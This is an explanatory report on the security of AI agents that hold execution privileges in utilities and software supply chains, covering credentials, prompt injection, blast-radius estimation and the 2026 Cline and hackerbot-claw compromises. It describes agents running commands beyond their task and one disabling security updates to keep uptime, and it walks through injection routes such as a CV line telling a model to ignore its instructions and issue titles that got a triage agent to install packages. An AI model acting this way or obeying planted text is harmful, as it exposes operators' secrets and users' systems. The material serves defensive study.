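# AI agents with execution privileges in critical infrastructure and supply chains: security risks and assurance

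## What it means to let an agent execute actions

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, without a person directing each step. Many agents only read and write text, for example to search documents, summarise them or answer questions. Others hold execution privileges, which are permissions to change a system rather than only read it or give advice about it. Such an agent can publish software, place an order with a supplier or alter a setting in a waterworks. Companies have automated all of these jobs for decades with ordinary programs, which follow steps that a programmer wrote beforehand. An agent instead works out its steps as it goes, partly from text that it encounters along the way, and most of the security problems in this subject start from that difference.

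### The parts of an agent

An agent is built around a model, nearly always a large language model (LLM), which is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict how a given text continues. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, divides an agent into perception, a "brain", memory and action. Perception takes in outside data (web pages, emails, documents, equipment readings), the "brain" is the model, which reads that data together with its instructions and plans what to do, memory keeps information from one step or session to the next, and action uses tools to carry out the plan. A tool is any operation that the surrounding software offers the model, such as looking up a stock level or running a command. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard through which agents find and call tools.

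The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, adds execution privileges to the list of an agent's parts. This is sensible because widening an agent's permissions changes the risk even when its model and tools stay the same.

An agent usually receives its permissions as credentials, or tokens, which are secrets that prove to a system that their holder may perform certain actions. An API key is a fixed string that opens a service to any program presenting it. A bearer token also works for anyone who holds it, but it can carry limits on what it opens and for how long. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that neither kind proves who is presenting it, and that people often leave both unprotected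 in configuration files and logs. An agent that carries these secrets across many tools and networks creates more places where they can leak. The problem is old and common enough that in September NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting tokens.

### One request, from instruction to action

Suppose the storeroom manager of a water utility types a message asking for two more spare seals for pump 4 if there are fewer than two in stock. The application, the ordinary program that surrounds the model, combines its standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the manager's message into a prompt, which it sends to the model. The model replies with a structured request containing the name of a tool (look up stock) and the values the tool needs (the part number). The lookup has not run yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, written for developers who build on the company's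 Claude models, states that the model only emits the request and that other software carries it out.

The application looks up the stock, finds one seal and adds that result to the conversation. The model then outputs a request to order two seals from the usual supplier. The application attaches a credential and sends the order to the supplier's purchasing system, which checks the credential and books the order. This booking is the first change outside the conversation. The application passes the confirmation back to the model, which writes a sentence for the manager. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop in five steps. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, note that an agent may repeat the loop many times, fetching more data and more tools for the model each time.

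Authority passes from the manager to the tool along with the data. The manager is allowed to spend the utility's money up to some limit, and delegates part of that power to the agent by letting the application hold a credential. The application passes that power to the tool when it attaches the credential to the order. The supplier's system accepts the order because it has a valid credential and the right format, without receiving the manager's instruction or the model's reasons for acting. The model's text therefore has no effect until a program with a credential acts on it, so the obvious place for the utility to put a check is after the model has asked for the order and before the application sends it.

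That check is not possible with every tool. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes client tools, which run in the operator's own application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's machines and return their results in the same response. The operator's code therefore cannot intercept a request to a server tool before Anthropic executes it.

Instead of delegating, the manager could have given the agent a personal login. NIST reports that this is now common but objects that it destroys accountability, since the supplier's log would show the manager placing every order. Proper delegation gives the agent its own identity and ties that identity to the person it works for. OAuth 2.0, a widely used authorisation standard on which MCP relies, implements this through tokens that can cover part of a person's rights for a limited time. This supports least privilege,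 the rule that an agent gets only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST's design tenets of 27 October 2026 also treat every agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it serves and traceable to whoever launched it.

### Advising, acting after approval, acting alone

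An advisory agent tells the manager that seals are running low, and the manager places the order. An agent that needs approval to act fills in the order, and the application holds it until the manager confirms. An agent that acts alone orders the seals and reports afterwards.

An agent that can act only after a manager approves already has execution privileges. Its credential can place an order, and only a rule in the application makes the agent wait for approval. Someone who steals the credential can place orders without approval unless the supplier's system also requires the manager's confirmation.

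These grades apply better to individual actions than to whole agents, because one agent may look up stock on its own, need approval to place an order, and only advise on a change of supplier. An operator's claim to keep "a human in the loop" therefore means little unless it is clear which actions the human approves.

An agent's grade can also change in use. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people who receive too many approval requests learn to click "allow" without reading. The agent is then in effect acting alone, although nobody has changed a setting. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a purchasing agent whose output other agents gradually come to trust without checking. When another program carries out advice unchecked, giving that advice is in effect taking the action. Zhang and colleagues explain that when a model can act, a false statement that would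 otherwise be misinformation can become a deleted file or an unauthorised transfer of money. The possible harm grows with what the agent's credentials allow.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

In prompt injection, someone places text in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction from its operator. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a mild example in which a recruiter's program asks an LLM to score whether a CV meets the requirements of a job. One candidate, who has no access to the program, hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview, and the model may comply.

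The weakness comes from how LLMs work. In SQL injection, an older attack, text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this completely by writing queries that keep commands and data separate, because database engines treat the two differently. An LLM predicts the next fragment of text from a single stream that contains both the recruiter's words and the candidate's. Developers can label outside text, train models to give priority to the operator's instructions, and filter for known attacks. David C thinks these measures only make a successful attack less likely, and that it is quite possible nobody will ever fix the weakness entirely.

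When someone with fewer rights gets a trusted program to use its greater rights on their behalf, the program is called a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run) at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler would write debugging output to any file the user named. It also had permission to write to its home directory, where it kept usage statistics, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the billing records.

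Hardy argued that the problem arose because the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using when it opened a file. He proposed using capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The user would have to supply a capability for the debugging output, and could not supply one for the billing file.

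Like the compiler, an agent can be tricked into misusing its authority, but it is harder to protect. It holds its operator's credentials and reads text from almost anyone. David C accepts that designers can fix the classical confused deputy problem but calls LLMs "inherently confusable", so designers can only reduce the likelihood of a successful attack on them and the damage it does.

Prompt injection and the confused deputy problem overlap, but either can occur without the other. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and can write to every part of a company's file systems. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group openly asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. The request contains no hidden text, but the agent is still a confused deputy because it used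 rights that the insider did not have. Conversely, a chatbot without tools that follows an injected instruction only gives a bad answer.

### Operational technology

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes and equipment, such as pumps, breakers and valves. For example, a water tank may need to stay about half full. A sensor measures the level, and a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer on the site, compares the reading with a target value, called the set point. The PLC then drives an actuator, here a motor that opens or closes the inlet valve. It repeats this continuously without human attention.

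Operators supervise many such loops at once through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which collects readings from the process and shows them on a screen called the human-machine interface. Operators can also change set points from that screen. Another machine, the historian, stores past readings for analysis.

Engineers commonly organize this equipment using the Purdue model, which has levels from 0 to 5 and separates the plant's networks from the office's. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, lists established and potential uses of AI at each level.

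| Purdue level | What sits there | Examples of AI use from CISA |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for spotting anomalies or balancing loads |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, distributed control systems, operators' screens | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator |
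| 3: site-wide supervision | Manufacturing execution systems, historians | Forecasts of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Office IT | Agents and LLMs for business processes; joint analysis of OT and IT data |

According to CISA, predictive models typically work on levels 0 to 3, while LLMs typically stay on levels 4 and 5, often using data exported from the plant. An LLM agent in the office cannot move a valve unless someone gives it a network connection to the lower levels and a credential that a system there will accept.

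In CISA's guidance, "safety" always means functional safety, which is the protection of people and property from the physical process, and "security" means the protection of information and systems. A safety function is an independent mechanism that puts a process into a safe state regardless of what the main controller or the agent does. For example, a float switch cuts off the inlet pump when the tank is nearly full.

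### Supply chains for software and for goods

The software supply chain is the outside code, tools, registries and build systems through which software reaches the people who run it. Developers assemble much of a typical program from packages, which are bundles of other people's code downloaded from registries such as the Python Package Index (PyPI). Their build and release pipeline, often called CI/CD, then tests the code, packages it and publishes it to users. The pipeline uses a publishing token to authenticate to the registry, and anyone who obtains a valid token can release a version under the project's name. Users who update automatically will install that version without reviewing it.

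Agents both deploy and use software in the supply chain. Booth and colleagues list automated deployment pipelines that use agents among the cases NIST might study. Agents also use packages and tools, and some load new ones while they run. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn of "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool under the same name as a legitimate one or a similar name.

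The supply chain for goods also depends on messages. A purchase order commits the buyer, a payment instruction moves money, and a shipping instruction directs a warehouse or carrier to send goods. An agent that can send these messages can bind its company. In the six agencies' purchasing scenario, an organisation gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contract files. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can then alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every entry carries the trusted agent's identity.

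### Whose agent, and whose systems

The seal-ordering agent belongs to the utility and acts on a supplier's system. Other companies' agents can also act on the utility's systems, as when the supplier's agent logs in to the utility's stock records to plan deliveries, or a vendor's tool connects to adjust a pump. The utility can switch off its own agent, read its logs and narrow its permissions. It cannot do this with another company's agent and can only control what its own systems accept, including by withdrawing any credential it has issued.

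Official work so far has mostly focused on the organisation that runs the agent. Booth and colleagues concentrate on agents inside an enterprise and leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published practices for handling an "SI control incident". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September executive order requires US federal agencies to use for AI.) As the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains, the target in an ordinary cybersecurity incident is a computer system or the information on it, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem. The definition covers only significant actions that nobody instructed, which excludes those resulting from prompt injection because the agencies treat them as instructed by the attacker.

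That suits a laboratory that wants to know whether its own agent departed from its task, but it helps an outside party much less. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, counts roughly 30 incidents that four AI developers disclosed between July and October 2026, and estimates that about half reached an outside party. Those affected included a security vendor and 14 other systems that installed a malicious package from PyPI. The author sells security services, and the count is his own. Still, the package shows how an outsider's agent can reach a system without being invited or given a credential.

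### Assurance

An operator who is confident that the seal-ordering agent will never spend more than 500 dollars has assurance only if someone else can check the grounds for that confidence. Those grounds might be a spending limit in the supplier's purchasing system, a record of tests in which that system refused larger orders, and the supplier's own log of what it received. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence of this kind, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use.

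The agent's own report that it stayed within the limit is poor evidence that it did. The TechRadar piece recommends treating an agent's account of itself as a claim and keeping records where the agent cannot reach them. NIST's tenets likewise call for a tamper-evident trail that the agent cannot alter. Repeating a test is also less conclusive than with ordinary software. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners note that an agent may act differently on prompts that look identical, so a single refusal proves little about the next request. A limit in the purchasing system is easier to vouch for because it applies to every order, regardless of the model's output.

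## Estimating how much harm an agent's privileges allow

An operator can work out how much harm an agent's credentials would allow if the model's output were as bad as possible, even though nobody can list every possible output in advance. The blast radius of an agent or credential is everything that its failure or compromise can damage, including systems that trust its output. The time to containment is the time from a harmful action until its effects stop spreading.

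To estimate both, the operator lists the agent's actions and credentials, traces what each credential gives access to and who relies on the results, and marks the irreversible actions. The operator then compares how long containment takes with how long the damage takes to happen. The hypothetical seal-ordering agent at the water utility again serves as an example.

### Listing actions and credentials

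The list should contain everything the agent could do with its credentials, regardless of its instructions. The utility wants the agent to look up stock and order seals. If the agent's credential for the supplier's purchasing system also lets it change delivery addresses and cancel other employees' orders, those actions belong on the list even if the prompt forbids them. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, likewise derives the blast radius from an agent's effective capabilities, because a warning in the prompt doesn't remove any of them.

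Operators easily overlook credentials that they never meant to give the agent. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) uses the term "ambient authority" for the permissions that an agent's tools inherit from the machine they run on. If that machine holds keys to the company's cloud storage, any command the agent runs can use them.

Goel tested this with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 that could read and write files, run commands, make web requests and start a pipeline. When secrets were stored in environment variables, which are settings that programs on the machine can read, the agent exposed them in all ten runs. After Goel cleaned up the environment, it exposed none in another ten. In a separate task that needed only the file tools, the agent also ran commands in four of ten runs. The tests used one model and made-up tasks, with ten runs per setup, so they do not measure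 how often this happens in practice, but they show why the list has to cover the machine as well as the tools the operator chose.

### Following credentials and trust

The operator next traces which services each credential opens, and what those services open in turn. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (2026) gives a way to turn the result into a number. Each service $v$ gets a weight $w(v)$ for how much its loss would matter, and each point $x$ that an attacker might compromise gets a probability $p(x)$. The blast radius is then

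$$BR = \sum_{x} p(x) \sum_{v \in \mathrm{Reach}(x)} w(v)$$

where $\mathrm{Reach}(x)$ is the set of services that an attacker can get to from $x$.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the utility gives its payment system a weight of 50, purchasing 10 and stock records 5, and that one master credential opens all three. If the agent holds that credential and has a 4% chance of compromise in a year, the sum is 0.04 × 65 = 2.6. The utility could instead give the agent a token that opens only purchasing and lock the master credential away, where its yearly chance of compromise is 0.5%. The sum is then 0.04 × 10 + 0.005 × 65, or about 0.7. Principals that are likely to be compromised, such as an agent that reads text from strangers, should therefore control little of value.

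The formula is better for comparing two designs than for predicting a loss. It counts a service once for every point from which an attacker can reach it, and its probabilities are usually guesses. It also does not show the worst case, which is 65 in both designs because the master credential still exists.

Some actions let an agent use permissions much greater than its own. Goel describes build and release pipelines as privilege amplifiers, because an agent confined to a locked-down container can start a workflow that runs elsewhere with production credentials and permission to deploy software. If the agent can also write the script that the workflow runs, it effectively has all of the workflow's rights. To estimate the possible harm, the operator has to trace what each action can trigger, and what that can trigger in turn, until the chain ends.

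Agents that delegate work to sub-agents need the same treatment. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a scheme in which each delegation can only narrow the scope, and each action uses up part of a fixed blast-radius budget before it runs. It proves that a sub-agent cannot reach anything its parent could not, so an attacker who takes over the sub-agent gets only the scope and budget left at that point in the chain. The proof assumes that the infrastructure rates every resource sensibly and enforces the budget.

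Permissions can also combine across agents that nobody thinks of as a chain. For example, a company might have one agent that updates suppliers' bank details and another that pays approved invoices. Each agent's permissions are reasonable, but together the two can send the company's money to any account. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that least privilege is necessary but misses this kind of exposure, and offers a way to screen for it. The screening uses only the permissions, so it can identify combinations worth reviewing but cannot show that the agents would ever use those permissions together.

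An agent's blast radius also includes the people and systems that act on its output, and they are often the largest part of it. Tracing credentials doesn't identify them. An agent that publishes software may hold a token for a single registry entry and no credential for any user's computer, yet its code runs on every computer that installs the package. The seal-ordering agent has no access to the supplier's warehouse, but the warehouse ships whatever the agent orders. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that if one agent fully trusts another, a compromise of the second also affects the first.

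### Marking what nobody can undo

*Can You Undo It?*, a preprint by Waghmare and Sufi (17 November 2026), sets three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were: the earlier state was recorded in full, the person or agent responsible can already write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. The seal order fails the last condition as soon as the supplier receives it. The utility may be able to cancel the order and get a refund, but that is compensation, which may leave costs behind.

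Waghmare and Sufi sort tools into five classes, from R0 for those that only read to R4, which covers deliberate disclosure to outsiders and any call that their classifier does not recognise. They put 333 of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers in R0 and 115 in R4, so R4 holds more than half of the tools that do more than read. Their labels are drafts made with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, again with AI suggestions, he agreed with 75, rated 67 higher and rated 6 lower. The figures are therefore a rough guide to how common R4 tools are, and an operator cannot rely on a tool's label alone.

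Undoing an agent's action can cause further damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file brought back its original contents but erased edits that someone else had made after the agent's. Deleting a database table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added. A backup also can't be relied on if the failure that destroys the original data can destroy the backup too. Jarmak discusses a database incident in which a single failure could reach both the main data and the recovery data, and warns that a recovery procedure can pass its tests while depending on credentials whose compromise would destroy it.

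Resetting an agent does not undo the changes it has made in the world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates these changes from the agent's context, which an operator can always roll back to an earlier point. It counts an action as irreversible when no compensation exists or the cost of compensating is prohibitive. Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, proposes a design that saves the state before any destructive action, but accepts that restoring that state cannot recall an email or undo a call to another company's service.

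A reversible action may still do serious harm before someone undoes it. An operator can reopen a valve that an agent closed, but a hospital may have gone without water in the meantime. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners therefore recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact and likelihood as well as reversibility.

### Comparing time to containment with time to damage

Suppose an agent publishes a bad package that users install 600 times an hour. If the maintainers withdraw it after eight hours, users will have installed it 4,800 times, compared with 600 times if they withdraw it after one hour. This example is invented, but it resembles the real compromise of the coding tool Cline in 2026.

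Withdrawing the package an hour sooner prevents another 600 installations, but it does not remove the package from computers that already have it. If the package steals credentials, the attacker can keep using them, so the effects are not contained until users have removed the package and replaced the credentials. An operator who counts only the time to withdrawal will underestimate the time to containment.

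In the second invented example, an agent raises the set point of a water tank, and the tank will overflow in 20 minutes. It takes 5 minutes for an alarm to reach the operator, 10 for the operator to decide what to do and 2 for the valve to close. The valve is therefore closed after 17 minutes, 3 minutes before the tank would overflow.

Now suppose the agent changes two tanks at once, and the same operator has to deal with them one at a time. The table gives the minutes since the agent's action.

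| Event | First tank | Second tank |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm reaches the operator | 5 | 5 |
| Operator decides | 15 | 27 |
| Valve is closed | 17 | 29 |
| Tank overflows if the valve is still open | 20 | 20 |

The second tank overflows for 9 minutes before its valve closes. If the operator turned to it while the first valve was still moving, it would be safe after 27 minutes, still too late. With $n$ tanks handled strictly in turn, the last is safe after $5 + 12n$ minutes, whereas an agent can change all of the settings in seconds. To save both tanks in turn, the operator would have to make each decision in five and a half minutes or less. The utility could instead fit each tank with a float switch that stops the inflow without waiting for anyone.

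Response times also include steps that are easy to forget. An August survey of critical infrastructure from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, makes the time from detection to containment one of its criteria for assurance (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026). The survey counts from when the incident or unsafe behaviour begins, and includes the time needed to check the alert, interpret it, escalate it, get approval, act and confirm that the danger has passed. A 3-minute margin is too short if the person who must approve closing the valve takes 4 minutes to answer the phone. Operators can get realistic values for these steps only by running drills with the staff who would be on duty.

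For some actions, a faster response does not reduce the harm. If the agent sends an irreversible payment, the damage is complete when the bank accepts the instruction, so a check is useful only before then.

### Shared failures and misleading logs

Estimates often assume that separate safeguards fail independently. Suppose a second agent reviews the first agent's orders, and each misses one harmful instruction in ten. Both miss only one in a hundred if their mistakes are unrelated, but if they run on the same model and the same wording fools them, both may miss one in ten, and the reviewer adds no protection. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend using redundant agents to check each other's outputs, but this helps only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes. Fokou's design combines fixed rules, pattern matching and a separate LLM because one attack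 is unlikely to defeat all of them.

The same applies between organisations. Thapa and colleagues point out that operators sharing a model, a software library or an update channel can all fail at once after a single upstream compromise. Two water companies with no shared pipes may still use the same vendor's agent. Such dependencies existed long before AI, but Thapa and colleagues expect a small number of widely used models to make them more common. Protective systems can also worsen a failure, for example when several automated controllers react to each other and amplify a disturbance.

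Logs mainly affect the time to containment. Entries under a trusted agent's name, as in the six agencies' purchasing scenario, can delay detection, because detection tools usually look for unusual activity, and orders and payments are normal for a purchasing agent. In the tank example, the 5-minute detection time depends on a level sensor that works independently of the agent. A company whose only evidence is the agent's own activity log might not notice an altered contract until a supplier complained weeks later. The operator should therefore identify, for every harmful action on the list, a signal that would reveal it and that the agent cannot affect.

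### Checking the estimate for gaps

The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners sorts the risks of agents into five categories. An operator can use these as a checklist for what the estimate may have missed, though the guidance gives no probabilities for them.

| Risk category | Example in the guidance | What to change in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | A company reviews a purchasing agent's broad access only when it first deploys the agent | Repeat the list of credentials regularly |
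| Design and configuration | A customer-support agent relies on old permission checks, and an attacker moves from it to the agents for billing and refunds | Include neighbouring systems that nothing separates from the agent |
| Behaviour | An agent with the task of maximising uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts | Include permitted actions that nobody would ask for |
| Structure | Agents keep handing each other unclear tasks until the system runs short of resources, then accept invented outputs as true | Allow for one fault spreading to every connected agent |
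| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and scattered logs hide which one caused it | Allow more time to find and correct the cause |

The CSIRO survey examines how harm develops across whole infrastructures. Thapa and colleagues use 226 sources to derive five dimensions of risk: new capabilities for attack and defence, routes of infiltration, propagation between systems, control authority (who or what really decides the outcome) and the capacity to respond. They illustrate these with a hypothetical electricity company whose AI assistant helps staff diagnose faults.

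In the example, an attacker uses AI to prepare a targeted manipulation, which is a matter of capability. The attacker then infiltrates the system by tampering with a document that the assistant consults, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. An operator under time pressure accepts it, formally holding control authority but not really exercising it. The result puts stress on neighbouring systems, and other tools reuse the same false information, so the failure propagates. Containment takes longer because the company and its vendor have not agreed who is responsible for what, which is a weakness in their capacity to respond. Tracing who trusts the assistant's output would have revealed this sequence, whereas a list of its execution privileges would have missed it because the assistant only gives advice.

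The survey also includes "shadow AI", AI that employees use without approval. No estimate can cover agents the operator does not know about, so the operator has to look for them before relying on the total.

The evidence behind the dimensions is uneven. Thapa and colleagues assign 157 sources to capability but only 23 to propagation between systems, though a source can count towards several dimensions. They acknowledge that the evidence on propagation is sparse because such cascades are hard to observe. The counts reflect how much people have written on each subject, not how often failures occur, so the operator should treat a cascade between utilities as a plausible worst case with an unknown probability.

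### Whether agents differ in kind from ordinary automation

Fokou claims that giving a language model execution privileges creates a security problem "not one of degree but of kind", because an agent can act and a chatbot cannot. This is true, but ordinary scripts have always been able to delete files and send payments, so the argument does not show that an agent is different in kind from the automation companies already run.

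The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners take the opposite position. They advise organisations to handle AI security within existing cyber security frameworks because, in their view, AI systems are IT systems and face many of the same threats. Fokou's own remedies support the agencies' position, because he takes them from established practice: the separation of privileges in OpenSSH (a widely used program for logging in to remote machines), older rules on the flow of classified information, and the transaction logs of databases. Goel also finds that many of the risks come from tools with excessive permissions and inherited authority rather than from new vulnerabilities.

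In their conclusion, however, the agencies accept that agents bring risks beyond those of traditional software, and they note that rules designed for human staff do not always work for agents. Thapa and colleagues regard decisions made too fast for human oversight as qualitatively new. Speed alone is a less convincing difference, since industrial controllers have adjusted valves faster than any person could for decades, but those controllers follow steps that an engineer wrote and tested beforehand.

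Fokou's experiment gives some idea of how many harmful actions conventional controls can deal with. He sent 280 harmful actions directly to his system's checks, as if an attacker had already taken over the model. By his count, fixed rules on actions and their targets decided 43 cases, and a layer that combined pattern matching with a trained classifier decided 163. Another 73 needed a separate LLM to judge them, and one went to a simulated human. Three attacks got through, including the deletion of a temporary file that the LLM considered low-risk. A fixed rule can always forbid changes to a system's configuration, but whether an agent should delete a particular temporary file depends on its task. The experiment is weak evidence of how well the system would work elsewhere, because Fokou tightened the rules after early tests revealed gaps.

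The dispute matters less for a stolen credential than for a mistake. A thief with a publishing token can do the same damage whether the token came from a script or an agent. When nothing is stolen, a reviewer can read a script and see that it uses only two of its ten permissions. The reviewer cannot do this for an agent, which may use any of the ten in any order after reading an unexpected sentence. An organisation can therefore keep agents under the same access reviews and incident plans as its other software, as the agencies advise, but it should base its estimate of harm on everything the agent's credentials permit.

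## Agents in software build and release pipelines

A build and release pipeline runs code automatically, holds publishing tokens, and produces software that people install on trust. Even an agent with few permissions in the pipeline may therefore give attackers a short path to thousands of other people's computers. In early 2026, attackers tried to use such paths in several well-known projects, and in some cases succeeded.

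### How a pipeline magnifies an agent's rights

These attacks took place on GitHub, a site where developers keep source code in repositories. Anyone with an account can report a problem by opening an issue. They can also copy a repository, change the copy and propose the changes to the maintainers in a pull request. GitHub Actions, the site's pipeline service, runs workflows, which are lists of steps that start at a set time or when an event occurs, such as a new issue. Each workflow runs with a token for the repository, and maintainers can add other secrets, such as the publishing token for a package registry.

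A stranger can therefore start a workflow on a machine that holds the maintainers' secrets. This is harmless if the workflow only counts the words in an issue. But if it runs a script from the stranger's pull request, or passes the stranger's text to an agent that can run commands, the stranger may be able to use those secrets.

Goel calls pipelines privilege amplifiers and describes two further dangers from agents that can start workflows. A workflow's logs may contain tokens that the agent can read, and an agent that starts several workflows in a row may bypass an approval that a deployment would normally require.

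### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool that developers install as a code editor extension or a command-line program. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added a workflow in which an agent built on Anthropic's Claude read each new issue and wrote a first response. In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan traced a path from this agent to Cline's publishing tokens. Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), describes the same path.

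The attack path began with a setting that let any GitHub user start the agent by opening an issue. The workflow copied the issue's title into the agent's prompt, so an attacker could put instructions in the title. Restricting the trigger to people with write access would have blocked the attack at this step, but it would also have defeated the agent's purpose, which was to answer people outside the project.

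The agent's tools were easier to restrict. It could run shell commands and write files, although sorting issues required neither. An attacker could inject instructions to install a malicious package, whose installation script would run before the model could inspect it. Khan recommended limiting the agent to reading files and to the few GitHub operations that sorting requires. A deceived agent could then still have posted a bad reply, but it could not have run the attacker's code.

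The machine that would run that code held little worth stealing. The workflow's token could edit issues and read the source code but not change it, and the only other secret was the key for using Claude. However, the workflow and Cline's release workflows shared a build cache, which stores downloaded dependencies to save time. On GitHub, any workflow that runs on a project's default branch can write to that branch's cache, even if it was never meant to use one.

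A workflow cannot overwrite an existing cache entry, but since November 2025 GitHub has deleted old entries as soon as a repository's cache exceeds 10 GB. An attacker could therefore fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine entries, then replace them with altered ones. Cline's nightly release workflow loaded its dependencies from the cache and would have run the attacker's code. Downloading the dependencies afresh would have blocked the attack at this step and added a few minutes to each build.

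The nightly workflow held publishing tokens for three registries. Cline used them to publish nightly test versions, but they could also publish ordinary releases. This was because two of the registries tie a token to the publisher instead of to one extension, and on npm, the third, Cline used the same package for both kinds of release. If Cline had used a separate publisher account and package for nightly versions, someone who stole the tokens could have published only those versions.

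Khan reported the problem privately to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to reach the company. When he published his findings on 9 February, Cline removed the workflow within half an hour and began replacing its tokens. But it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The npm page that Cline checked afterwards showed no active tokens because it did not list that one. The next day, someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to hold working credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked everything. Trying the old token would have revealed the mistake, and Cline now requires a check of this kind.

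At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, an unknown person used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. About eight hours later, Cline released a clean version and revoked the token. The security firm StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Another firm, Socket, put the package's usual downloads at around 90,000 a week in a report reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. That rate would produce about 4,300 downloads in eight hours, so the count was close to normal. Some of the downloads probably went to automated build machines, so the number of people affected is unknown.

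Cline version 2.3.0 differed from the last genuine release only in its package manifest, which had a new version number and an added instruction to install OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. OpenClaw is not malware, and Rizwan describes the impact on users as low. *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in the public OSV database, nevertheless lists the release as malicious code. That classification is reasonable because users had not agreed to the installation. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* points out that the same mechanism could have installed a program that steals credentials.

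### What Khan showed, what Cline confirmed and what is inferred

Khan demonstrated only the beginning of the attack path, using a copy of Cline's repository. He tested titles containing injected instructions, and the agent followed them in every attempt. He worked out the later steps from Cline's configuration and his earlier research on GitHub's cache. In a statement that the AI Incident Database reproduces, he says he did no overt testing on Cline's own repository.

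Cline confirmed that any user could trigger the agent, that the shared cache could be used to reach the publishing tokens, and that someone used the token Cline had failed to revoke. It also audited the releases since 21 December and found no other unauthorised version.

SafeDep notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief obtained the token. The evidence that the thief used the issue-sorting agent is circumstantial but fairly strong. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, used an archive of GitHub activity to recover an issue opened on Cline's real repository on 28 January, twelve days before Khan published. Its title contained instructions much like the ones Khan had tried on his copy of the repository, which was public at the time. Khan had also noticed failures in the nightly release jobs between 31 January and 3 February that looked like traces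 of cache tampering. If the token leaked then, someone had it for about two weeks before using it, and containment took much longer than the eight hours the bad version was live.

### The hackerbot-claw campaign

Ten days after the Cline release, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking several projects. The account, created on 20 February, described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. SC Media's *AI bot facilitates sweeping GitHub repository compromise* reports that it claimed to have scanned nearly 47,391 repositories. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper describe the campaign from inside Datadog, one of the targets, in *When an AI agent came knocking*. They count 16 pull requests and two issues across nine repositories between 27 February and 2 March.

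*hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) and *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) reconstruct the individual attacks. Most exploited well-known workflow mistakes unrelated to AI. Some workflows ran code from a stranger's pull request with the repository's permissions. Others inserted a branch or file name into a shell command, so the machine could run a command contained in the name. In two repositories, the attacker instead tried prompt injection against the maintainers' agents.

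| Repository | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| avelino/awesome-go | Altered script in a pull request | Code ran; the attacker took a token with write access |
| project-akri/akri | Altered script in a pull request | Code ran |
| aquasecurity/trivy | Altered build step in a pull request | Code ran; the attacker gained control of the repository |
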